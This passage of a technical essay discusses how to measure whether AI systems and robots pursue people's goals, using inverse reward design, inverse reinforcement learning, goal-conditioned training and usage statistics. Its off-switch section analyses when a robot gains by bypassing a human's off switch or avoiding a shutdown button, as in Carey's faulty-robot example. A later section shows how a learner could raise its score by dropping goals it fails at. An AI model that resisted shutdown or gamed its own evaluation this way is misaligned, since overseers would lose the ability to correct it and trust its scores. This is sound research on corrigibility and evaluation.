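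The exponent is large when the behaviour that the written reward produces in training would also score well under w. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written, so that w does not become more probable just because it rates everything highly. The last factor, P(w), is the prior.

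Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid they called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she trains it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also has lava on 5% of its squares, which she never thought to mention. In the simplest version, the robot has a lava sensor, but the written reward gives no weight to the sensor's reading. A robot that takes the written reward literally will drive through the lava.

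The posterior gives the robot no new information about whether lava is bad. Suppose two candidates for the true reward differ only in their weight on lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. The training map had no lava, so both candidates give the same value to every possible route on it, and the formula multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number. The posterior therefore keeps the prior odds of harmless against harmful lava. The robot avoids lava because it samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. If it maximised its average reward instead, a prior that spread the lava weight evenly around 0 would send it through the lava again, because the average weight would be 0.

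With this cautious planning, robots that used the posterior entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method still helped in harder versions, where the robot had no lava sensor, only a 50-number reading from each square. All the robots did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar squares that were good, such as one with an unexpected pot of gold.

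Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, also assumes a prior over true rewards is available. So an evaluator needs a goal distribution before she can use a written reward to narrow it. If the home robot's designer wrote and tested its reward in a showroom with one door, she can't learn from that reward whether owners are more likely to want the front or the back door locked.

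### Beliefs that let people correct a robot

In Lavaland the posterior is the robot's own belief. A related paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), examines when such a belief makes a robot accept correction. The robot aims to maximise a human's utility, but only she knows what that is, so the robot is uncertain how valuable its plan is to her. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

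Suppose the robot believes its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 8 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she lets a good plan proceed and stops a bad one, which is worth 0, so waiting is worth 9 on average. The robot therefore gains 1 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

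Certainty removes this incentive, because a robot that is sure the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks she will make the wrong decision one time in twenty, it expects 9.5 from waiting and 10 from acting, so it has a reason to bypass her. With the same error rate, the uncertain robot would still wait, since it expects 8.5 from waiting and 8 from acting.

A goal-tracking score can distinguish a robot that waits for the human's decision from one that bypasses her off switch. Let G be whether the human wants the plan carried out, and assume she decides correctly. If the robot waits, the outcome always matches G, and an evaluator who assigns a 0.9 probability to her wanting the plan computes a score of 0.469 bits. If the robot bypasses her, the score is 0. But a designer who is certain that she wants the plan computes 0 for both robots. Overconfidence about the goal would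 therefore prevent the designer, who is best placed to notice a disabled off switch, from using the score to detect it.

The basic game assumes that the robot's initial belief is the same distribution that generates the human's utility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having Nature choose the utility at random and reveal it to the human but not the robot. Real designers have to program a belief without knowing Nature's distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a designer who knows from market research how customers vary and builds a robot for a customer she hasn't met. They find that the robot is most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matches the true posterior. Making it less certain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers its value, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to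 choose from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that these results depend on the designer making no mistakes. In Carey's main example, only the human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and a safe one is worth 1. The robot has the right probabilities for θ, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can make the robot choose the safe action. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, in which case the human gets −50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of a game whose best possible outcome is worth 2.

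Adding a shutdown button worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns an expected value of at least 2 to carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. This improves the response table without changing anyone's beliefs. But the faulty robot will avoid the button if it has a route around it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately.

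The error in Carey's games is in the reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same failure after a trivial change. For example, in the off-switch game, suppose the plan is worth −10 to the human, but the robot's prior allows only +10 (with probability 0.9) and +2. When she reaches for the switch, the robot can't infer that the plan is harmful, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. It can only attribute her action to a mistake. If it expects her to be wrong one time in twenty, it calculates that acting is worth more than waiting (9.2 versus 8.74).

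A prior can prevent correction even if it includes the right goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this for a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes, X or Y, and the robot has to work out which. At a certain point, the only correct move towards X is to place a block at the side, while for Y a block at the side or on top will do. A person who wants Y therefore places a block at the side half the time, and a person who wants X always does. If the robot's initial belief in X is b, a block at the side changes it to

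$$P(X \mid \text{side}) = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When b is 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still thinks Y is more likely and finishes Y. A block on top would be even stronger evidence for Y. If b is below 1/3, the person can't make any move that gets the robot to build X, however rational the robot assumes she is. The robot builds Y whichever shape she wants, and its goal-tracking score is 0.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted Y could have placed a block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side indicates X. They prove that, in games where people can use actions to distinguish the goals in this way, one round of this reasoning lets the person obtain any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. If an evaluator considers the two shapes equally likely, the score rises from 0 to 1 bit.

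Earlier researchers doubted that this kind of interpretation was wise, since people don't always act like teachers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people even when it wrongly assumes they are acting like teachers. They demonstrate this only on the block-building task, and the guarantee doesn't cover tasks where no human action distinguishes two of the goals.

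### How a hint changes the score

The evaluator can update her own distribution too. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/4 on each of the four jobs, then reads in the owner's diary that guests are coming at eight. This suggests that the owner wants a room tidied, and she knows from experience that such hints correctly indicate whether the job involves a room or a door nine times out of ten. Bayes' rule gives her 0.45 for each room and 0.05 for each door, and H(G) falls from 2 bits to 1.469.

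Robot A, which handles rooms correctly, now scores 1.369 bits. Robot B, which tidies the kitchen whichever room the owner wants, scores 0.569. If the diary had pointed to the doors, these scores would have been reversed.

| | No hint | Hint points to rooms | Hint points to doors | Average over hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.5 | 1.369 | 0.569 | 0.969 |
| Score B | 1.5 | 0.569 | 1.369 | 0.969 |
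| Attainment A | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Attainment B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Neither robot has changed, yet the average score has fallen by more than half a bit. To see why, let D be the hint and consider how much the state of the house reveals about the goal and the hint together. The chain rule for mutual information splits this quantity in two ways:

$$I(S;G,D) = I(S;D) + I(S;G \mid D) = I(S;G) + I(S;D \mid G)$$

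If the robot never sees the diary, the state and the hint are independent once the goal is known. The last term is then 0, and rearranging gives

$$I(G;S \mid D) = I(G;S) - I(S;D)$$

The evaluator's score drops by the amount of information that the diary and the state of the house share. For both robots, the state shows for certain whether the owner wanted a room or a door. The diary had already supplied 0.531 bits of that information, so the score falls from 1.5 bits to 0.969. Dividing by H(G) doesn't undo the loss, because the normalised score also falls, from 0.75 to 0.969/1.469, or 0.66. As an evaluator's evidence improves, her average score for any robot that satisfies the independence condition can only stay the same or fall. Average attainment stays at 0.75 because it is a plain weighted average over goals.

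An individual hint can still raise a score. If the diary were right only 73% of the time and pointed to rooms, Robot A would score 1.57 bits, more than it did without a hint. So the rule that an evaluator must fix her distribution in advance also has to cover which evidence she uses.

The subtraction formula fails if the robot uses the same evidence as the evaluator. For example, a robot might ignore its owner and read her diary, tidying the kitchen when the diary suggests a room and locking the front door when it suggests a door. Without the diary, the evaluator would learn 0.531 bits about the goal from the state of the house. The state also fully reveals the diary's hint, which is 1 bit, so the formula would give 0.531 − 1 = −0.469, an impossible value. The correct answer is 0, since anyone who has read the diary knows what this robot will do. The same problem arises with a robot built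 by inverse reward design if the evaluator updates on the reward function that the robot's designer wrote. In such cases, the evaluator needs a separate response table for each possible piece of evidence.

The table also shows what happens when experts disagree. Suppose one designer is convinced that owners mostly want rooms tidied, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and a colleague has the same numbers with rooms and doors exchanged. Robot A scores 1.369 bits under the first designer's probabilities and 0.569 under the colleague's. An interviewer who averages their probabilities gets 1/4 for each job and a score of 1.5, higher than either designer's. Averaging the probabilities treats the disagreement as extra uncertainty about the owner, and Robot A gets credit for resolving it. Averaging the two scores gives 0.969 instead, so the rule for combining opinions has to specify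 whether it averages probabilities or scores.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The evaluator could calculate the effect of the diary because she knew how reliable it was. Evidence about goals more often comes from what people do, and then its reliability depends on how well they pursue what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working backwards from a person's actions to her reward function. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form. If O is a list of observed actions aᵢ in situations sᵢ, the posterior for a reward function R is

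$$P(R \mid O) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)\,P(R)$$

Here Q* is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterward. α measures confidence in her ability to choose well. Her actions provide no evidence when α is 0 and strong evidence when α is large.

Suppose the owner uses a control panel whose opening menu has two buttons, one for rooms and one for doors. The right button is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, so the model says that she presses the right one with probability e^α/(1+e^α). She presses the rooms button once. The goal distribution and the scores then depend on α:

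| α | Probability that she wants a room | H(G) | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| −2.2 | 0.1 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 1.37 |

A single button press is compatible with every row. The last row describes someone who usually presses the wrong button, perhaps because the panel is wired backwards. An evaluator who publishes a posterior without its α omits the number that determines which robot looks better and by how much.

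Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell on random simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Starting from a uniform prior, their method recovered rewards closer to the true ones and produced better policies. The agents it observed were nearly competent. One had almost finished learning its task, and the other planned not quite far enough ahead. People's mistakes are often more systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that if someone repeats the same mistake, inference with a model that allows only for random errors will count the mistake as a preference.

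Ramachandran and Amir also found that Ng and Russell's algorithm has an implicit prior. When the expert behaves perfectly and the observer knows everything the expert would do, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks at zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for copying an expert is the one that is optimal for the posterior's average reward function. A single reward function is therefore enough for copying, but a goal-tracking score needs the whole posterior.

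### Where the prior never washes out

Statisticians often reassure people who worry about the choice of prior that enough data will outweigh it. This is true of the choice between rooms and doors. If the evaluator is right that presses are 90% reliable, ten independent presses of the rooms button multiply the odds in favour of rooms by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, which would outweigh almost any prior.

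But each press of the rooms button is equally probable whether the goal is the kitchen or the lounge, so the presses never change the relative odds of the two. An evaluator who began with equal odds ends with a probability of 0.5 for each room, and Robot A scores 1 bit. If she began with the kitchen four times as likely as the lounge, she ends with 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.72 bits however many presses she records. The prior odds also stay fixed between different lava weights in Lavaland, and between any two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour.

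More varied evidence solves the problem of the rooms, since the owner's next menu would separate the kitchen from the lounge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper problem that more observation can't solve. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner. It includes her skill, habits and biases. Observers see only the combined result, π, the full pattern of what she does in each situation. The probability of that behaviour given a reward function R is

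$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The sum runs over possible planners p, so computing it requires a probability for each planner. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming a single planner, described by α. Without some assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every possible behaviour, because for any policy π there is a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

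Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. An owner who asks for a tidy kitchen every evening might want nothing and act purely from habit. She might want exactly what she does at each moment, for its own sake. Or she might hate everything she does and choose the worst option every time. Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that fits equally well, in which she has the reverse preferences and acts against them, like the owner in the last row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't eliminate these rivals. The consequences could be severe, because whatever policy a robot adopts, some reward function consistent with everything it has observed would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

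Nobody seriously believes that the owner hates tidy kitchens, so an evaluator can safely give the reversed planner a very low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. They note that people often agree about what others want and where others are irrational, and infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest from data.

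Milder cases are harder to judge. Suppose an owner asks the robot to check the front door five times every night. She may value the extra security, or she may be anxious and wish she could stop. Her requests are the same either way, so an evaluator couldn't tell which is true even from a year of logs. An evaluator who assigns a high probability to the goal "check the door five times" has assumed that her requests reflect what she wants, and will therefore mark down a robot that checks once and reassures her.

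## Using the training tasks of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn reward on many goals drawn at random, so its developer must specify a distribution over goals before training. An evaluator who can't get reliable probabilities from designers or from people's behaviour could use this distribution instead, since it is precise and already in the code. But developers choose it to help the system learn well, so it may be a poor description of what people want.

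### One policy for many goals

A policy is a rule that turns the current state into an action. If a robot learned a policy for tidying the kitchen, it would have to start again to learn to lock a door. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so one neural network can do both. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a goal g from the training distribution p(g).
2. Let the policy act for a while with g as its input.
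3. Compute a reward from how close the resulting state s is to g.
4. Adjust the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

The goal is usually itself a state, such as a position or a camera image, and the reward is often a distance d(s,g) with a minus sign. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g),\; s\sim \pi}\big[-d(s,g)\big]$$

A goal that rarely comes up contributes little to this average, and the policy may never learn it. The training distribution therefore affects the response table, as Robot A's stored probabilities did. If an evaluator also uses the training distribution for her score, she risks giving little weight to the goals that the robot practised least and probably does worst. Copying Robot A's stored probabilities carries the same risk.

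She might also copy the wrong numbers. Many developers use hindsight relabelling. If the robot aimed for one state and ended in another, the training program also stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second state. The robot then learns from a mixture of the goals it was given and the states it happened to reach, but p(g) in the code describes only the goals it was given.

### How the training objective limits the score from below

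Rewarding a robot for getting close to its goal turns out to be a way of raising mutual information. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by starting from the definition of the score:

$$I(S;G) = H(G) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(g\mid s)\big]$$

Here p(g|s) is the posterior of an observer who knows the response table and has seen the final state. Nobody can compute it when there are millions of possible states, so researchers substitute a guess, q(g|s). On average, a wrong guess gives the true goal a lower log probability than the posterior does, which makes the result a lower bound:

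$$I(S;G) \ge H(G) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(g\mid s)\big]$$

Suppose the guess is always a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on the final state. An observer who finds the room at 21 degrees guesses that the owner wanted about 21. The logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus 1/(2σ²) times the squared distance between g and s, so reducing the average squared distance raises the bound. Reducing that average is also the goal-conditioned objective when d is squared distance. H(G) doesn't depend on the policy, so we can leave it out of training, but it still counts in the score.

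For example, suppose owners are equally likely to want any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, and a thermostat typically misses by half a degree (as a root mean square). If σ is also half a degree, the bound is 2.27 bits. If the developer widens the range to 10–30 degrees and the thermostat is just as accurate, the bound rises by 1 bit to 3.27. Even if the typical miss on the wider range grows to three quarters of a degree, the bound is 2.37 bits, still higher than for the narrow range.

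Choi and colleagues note that a fixed bell curve generally gives a very loose bound. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has a score of 0, but its bound on the range from 15 to 25 is about −21 bits. An advantage of the fixed curve is that it has a built-in definition of reaching the goal, so large misses count as failures. A thermostat with a reversed dial, which heats to 16 degrees when the owner wants 24 and to 24 when she wants 16, fails by this definition, even though it has a high goal-tracking score for the same reason as Robot C, which did the wrong job every time. Developers can tighten the bound by training a network to produce the guess, but the network can learn that the dial is reversed, and the thermostat then appears to work again.

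### Where the training goals come from

In the simplest case, the developer chooses the goals by hand, for example by picking a region of floor for the robot to visit. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) names this as a weakness of goal-conditioned learning, because the choice takes expertise in the task and a badly sized region gives a loose bound. If the region is too small, the agent learns fewer skills than it could. If it is too large, the agent can't reach many of the goals and ends up in the same places when it tries to reach them.

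The paper proposes learning the region. Goals are drawn uniformly from a box, and the training objective is higher when the box is larger (through the entropy term) and when the policy can reach the goals inside it. The program alternates between training the policy on goals in and near the box and resizing the box to match what the policy can reach. In simulated navigation by a four-legged robot, agents with four stacked levels of policy covered an area over 100 times larger than in earlier work. The method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it can represent only uniform distributions.

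Developers can also draw goals from the states the agent has already visited. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called DISCERN that does this. It keeps a fixed number of past observations in a buffer, picks one uniformly at random as the goal for each attempt, and regularly replaces old entries with new ones. So an agent that sees through a camera never receives an impossible image as its goal, and harder goals enter the buffer as its skills improve.

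DISCERN learns its reward by training two networks. The first receives a goal image from a buffer of past observations and acts for a fixed number of steps. The second is given only the final state and is trained to identify the goal among decoys from the same buffer, which provides the reward for the first. Warde-Farley and colleagues drop H(G), the entropy of the goal distribution, from the training objective because it doesn't depend on either network's parameters. But it does depend on what the buffer contains. If a robot spends its time in front of a closed door, it will collect images of the door and keep practising with them as goals, unless the rule for replacing buffer entries corrects for this.

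### Spreading the goals evenly with Skew-Fit

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, argue that earlier researchers were wrong to ignore H(G), and propose a way to increase it. A uniform distribution over states would have the highest entropy, but a robot with a camera doesn't know which images are possible in its room. Skew-Fit therefore approaches the uniform distribution gradually:

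1. Draw goals from the current model of the goal distribution, q_t. Run the policy and record the N states it reaches.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, which is larger for states that the model considers rare.
3. Resample the recorded states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a new model, q_{t+1}, to the resampled states, and start again.

The probability of resampling a recorded state sₙ is

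$$p_{\text{skewed}}(s_n) = \frac{q_t(s_n)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} q_t(s_m)^{\alpha}}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

With α at 0, every recorded state would have the same weight and nothing would change. With α at −1, a state that the model considers ten times rarer gets ten times the weight. Suppose a robot finds a door closed 90% of the time, ajar 9% and wide open 1%. If the robot reaches every goal it receives and the model fits perfectly, setting α to −0.5 gives:

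| | Closed | Ajar | Wide open | H(G) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| After one round | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
| After two rounds | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.44 |

With α at −1, the three states would become equally likely after one round, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Values of α closer to 0 are safer when the model is inaccurate, because a small error in the probability of a rare state causes a large error in its weight.

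Pong and colleagues prove that the process converges to the uniform distribution if the set of valid states is bounded, each state has some chance of turning up, and the number of samples is unlimited. The policy and the model must also respond smoothly to changes in the goal distribution. The model doesn't have to match the frequencies of the visited states exactly, but its log probabilities must be positively correlated with the logs of those frequencies, and α must then be close enough to 0.

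They also assume that the states the robot reaches are at least as varied as its goals. They point out that a policy could otherwise ignore its goals and stay in one state. But a robot that moved at random could meet this condition while ignoring every goal, so convergence shows that the goals are diverse, but not whether the robot follows them.

Their experiments combined Skew-Fit with a method for learning to follow goals. In a simulated labyrinth, only Skew-Fit made significant progress among the methods they compared, which included DISCERN's way of choosing goals. They also had a real robot arm learn to open a door from camera images, with no reward for opening it. With an earlier method for setting goals, the arm began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours, was nearly perfect after five and a half, and reached a success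 rate of 95%. In simulation, the goals the model proposed without Skew-Fit nearly always showed a closed door. These comparisons are dated, but they show how much the choice of training goals can matter.

### A wider distribution or a better policy

Because I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S), a score can rise either because the goals G are more varied or because the final state S leaves less doubt about which goal the robot had. Suppose a robot does four equally likely jobs perfectly, and its developer then retrains it on sixteen equally likely jobs. The retrained robot confuses the jobs in pairs, so that when it is given either job in a pair, it always does the same one. Its score rises from 2 bits to 3, even though it now does the wrong job half the time.

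| | H(G) | H(G\|S) | Score | Normalised | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four jobs, all correct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixteen jobs, confused in pairs | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The score rises by 50% even though the robot now gets half of the requests wrong. A reader who sees both terms can tell that the extra bit came from the longer list.

In one real example, Choi and colleagues trained simulated robots with DIAYN, a method in which each goal is only a number and a classifier is trained to identify the number from the robot's state. A goal means whatever the robot ends up doing when it receives that number. To check whether the learned behaviors were useful for anything else, the researchers took target states from expert policies that moved at various speeds and used the classifier to convert each state into a goal. They then ran the robot with these goals and measured the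 squared error in its velocity.

The table compares training with 10 and 200 goals, using a version of hindsight relabelling that Choi and colleagues adapted to this method. The entropies are in bits, assuming that the goals are equally likely and that the original figures use natural logarithms. The score is a lower bound, so the remaining uncertainty is an upper bound.

| Robot and number of goals | H(G) | H(G\|S), at most | Score, at least | Goals identified | Velocity error |
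|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10 | 3.32 | 1.34 | 1.98 | 93.4% | 1.424 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | 7.64 | 2.80 | 4.84 | 84.4% | 0.814 |
| Humanoid, 10 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 2.68 | 95.3% | 0.312 |
| Humanoid, 200 | 7.64 | 2.67 | 4.97 | 76.6% | 0.866 |

The guaranteed score rose by more than 2 bits for both robots. In each case H(G) rose by 4.32 bits, and the limit on the remaining uncertainty also rose. The HalfCheetah's velocity error fell but the humanoid's nearly tripled, so an evaluator who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that both robots had improved.

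Normalising the bound helps a little, because its changes then match those in the velocity errors. It falls from 0.81 to 0.65 for the humanoid and rises slightly from 0.60 to 0.63 for the HalfCheetah. But a humanoid trained on 20 goals had a lower normalised bound than the one trained on 10 (0.75) and also a lower velocity error (0.183). The learning curves average only three training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. For a third robot, the Ant, the bound with 200 goals was negative, so it gives an evaluator no information.

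### Goals that the learner chooses for itself

If a learner controls p(g), it can also improve its score by avoiding the goals it gets wrong. For example, suppose Robot A's four jobs start out equally likely. A training program that adjusted the probabilities to maximise the robot's score could drop the job of locking the back door, which Robot A never does, and give each of the other three jobs a probability of 1/3. The score would rise from 1.5 bits to 1.585, and attainment from 0.75 to 1. The new score of 1.585 bits is the capacity of the robot's response table, which researchers call empowerment when they use it to measure how much an agent can influence its surroundings.

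A program that minimised H(G|S) alone would do worse still, because it could practise one goal for ever and have no uncertainty left. Including H(G) prevents this but doesn't protect any particular goal. In the example, H(G) falls from 2 bits to 1.585, which might alert an evaluator. If the program instead replaced the back door with an easy job, such as tidying the hall, H(G) would stay at 2 bits and H(G|S) would still fall to 0. Judging by both terms, the robot would then seem to have learned to follow its goals better. To notice the replacement, the evaluator would need to see the list of goals or test the robot on a distribution that the learner can't change.

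Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to guarantee that success on self-chosen goals carries over to goals from outside. In their system, one policy explores and produces goals, and a second policy learns to reach them. If the two goal distributions match, the environment is deterministic and each state corresponds to exactly one goal, the second policy's score is the same on both. For distributions that differ, they prove that the score on self-chosen goals can exceed the score on outside goals by at most

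$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

R_max is the most information any one outcome gives about an outside goal. ε measures how far the states produced by each of the first policy's skills diverge from p′(s), the distribution of states under the outside goals.

This limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the self-chosen and outside goals are the same four household jobs, all equally likely, and the robot does them perfectly. The true difference is 0. But each skill ends in a single state, while the outside distribution covers four, so ε is the natural logarithm of 4, as is R_max. The formula then allows a difference of 3.33 bits, which is more than the maximum possible score of 2 bits on this list. An evaluator would learn more by testing the robot directly on the outside goals.

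### Training goals and what people intend

A uniform distribution over possible states is a strange description of what people want. Suppose a kitchen contains ten objects, each of which could be in any of ten places, and the owner wants one particular arrangement. A uniform distribution over the ten billion possible arrangements gives that one a probability of one in ten billion. Nearly all of a robot's goal-tracking score would then reflect its ability to produce arrangements the owner doesn't want.

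Warde-Farley and colleagues wanted agents to master their environment, which the researchers took to mean reaching any reachable state. Pong and colleagues wanted a robot to prepare for tasks that a user might specify later. Broad practice makes sense for these purposes, even if it includes tasks that no user will request. But it gives an evaluator no evidence about which tasks users will request.

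Goals taken from past states have a similar problem, because they reflect what the robot has done. Hand-picked goals at least come from a person, and if the developer based them on customers' requests, they are evidence about what users want. But the evaluator would then do better to get the requests themselves, since developers often change how often each goal appears to help training. A developer might show the robot jammed locks every day because they are hard, even if owners meet one once a year.

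Benchmarks have goal distributions too. OGBench, a set of simulated movement and manipulation tasks, has five test goals for each environment. Researchers report the average success rate across the five, which gives each goal a probability of 1/5. The benchmark's designers chose these goals, so a method with a 60% success rate wouldn't necessarily satisfy 60% of real requests.

### When training goals differ from test goals

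*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, October 2026) gives a reason for caution about training on as wide a range of goals as possible and leaving the question of what people want until later. It studies policies that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They are trained with hindsight relabelling, which treats states that occurred later in a recording as if they had been the goal. The developer decides how much later, which determines how distant the training goals are.

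Zhou and colleagues measure how much a goal reveals about the next action when the current state is known, I(A;G|S). Suppose a robot is recorded tidying both the kitchen and the lounge every day, starting with the kitchen half the time. If the relabelled goal is the state after one job, it reveals which room the robot chose first, which is 1 bit of information. If the goal is the state after both jobs, it reveals nothing about the first choice, because both orders end with the same tidy house. A network trained only on the second kind of goal can predict the recorded actions just as well if it ignores the goal.

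They prove that this information never increases as the goal moves further into the future, if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. It decreases when different routes lead to the same later state, for example because the robot corrected an early mistake or could do several jobs in any order.

Training on distant goals also makes policies worse at reaching nearby ones. To separate this effect from the difficulty of long tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested the policies with a perfect planner that broke each task into subgoals at a fixed distance. Policies that only imitated the recordings got much worse at these short steps when their training goals had been more distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning got worse by a smaller amount, since they also learn how valuable each action is for reaching the goal. The researchers then changed the goal input slightly and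 measured how much the action changed. After training on distant goals, both kinds of policy responded less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was close.

They also replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the training goals with unrelated states from the recordings, and every method they tested got worse. More varied goals helped in Skew-Fit, where the robot tries to reach its new goals and so gets fresh experience of what they require. With fixed recordings, an unrelated goal is paired with actions that had nothing to do with reaching it, so widening p(g) can raise H(G) while training the policy to depend less on its goals.

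A policy that ignored its goals completely would score 0, but Zhou and colleagues did not show that this happens. They measured how sensitive actions are to small changes in the goal, which they acknowledge is not an estimate of mutual information.

As a remedy, they first train a policy on nearby goals only. They then train the full policy to match how strongly the first policy's actions depend on each part of the current state. On OGBench, this raised an existing method's success rate from 40% to 57% on a task with two cubes and from 4% to 30% on a task with three. With four cubes, the modified method reached only 3%, and on one of the puzzles it reached 15%, while a simpler method reached 95%. The original and modified methods were tested on the same five goals in each environment, so a wider goal distribution can't explain the gains.

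## Using the goals of a population of users

Developers choose training goals to help a system learn, so an evaluator might learn more about what people want by counting what they ask for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow this approach if the goal stays the same within each period of interaction that the evaluator counts. The resulting frequencies have the advantage of coming from real requests, but the evaluator must first decide whose requests to include and which of them express the same goal.

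### Sampling, classifying and counting

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of this kind in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The company takes a sample of conversations, has an AI classifier put each one in a category, and reports each category's share of the total. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer specific questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the person was using it for work, education or personal purposes.

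The June edition draws a new sample every day, whereas earlier editions each used a single week. A new classifier also sorts conversations by their main output into more than 30 categories. Among conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance. Anthropic puts conversational outputs (such as explanations and guidance) and written ones (such as documents) at about a third each, and code and technical work at about a sixth. That leaves about a sixth for everything else, including the 7% with no identifiable output.

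If an evaluator treats these groups as goals, H(G) is about 1.92 bits. She could also merge two of the groups or split off the largest categories:

| List | Approximate shares | H(G) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad groups | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.92 |
| Conversational and written merged | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.25 |
| Explanations, guidance, and documents and reports split off | 0.17, 0.11, 0.05, 0.15, 0.18, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.73 |

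An assistant that always produced the right kind of output would score 1.25, 1.92 or 2.73 bits, depending on the list. A finer classification would raise this limit much further. For the January edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. With 3,000 tasks and that share, H(G) could be as high as 10.4 bits. Each of the other tasks would then account for an average of about one conversation in 3,900.

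A more serious problem for this purpose is that the June categories describe what Claude produced. That makes sense for Anthropic's report, which is meant to study economic effects, but an evaluator needs to know what the user wanted. Suppose she tried to learn the household goals from a log of what Robot A did. Robot A locks the front door whichever door its owner asks for, so if the four jobs are equally common, a quarter of the log entries would be for the kitchen, a quarter for the lounge, half for the front door and none for the back door. If she took these as the goals, she would compute an entropy of 1.5 bits and a score of 1.5 bits, which gives a perfect normalised score of 1. Any system would get a perfect score this way, because she would be comparing its outputs with themselves. She should classify the requests instead, ideally without showing the classifier the responses.

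### Which people, which product and which month

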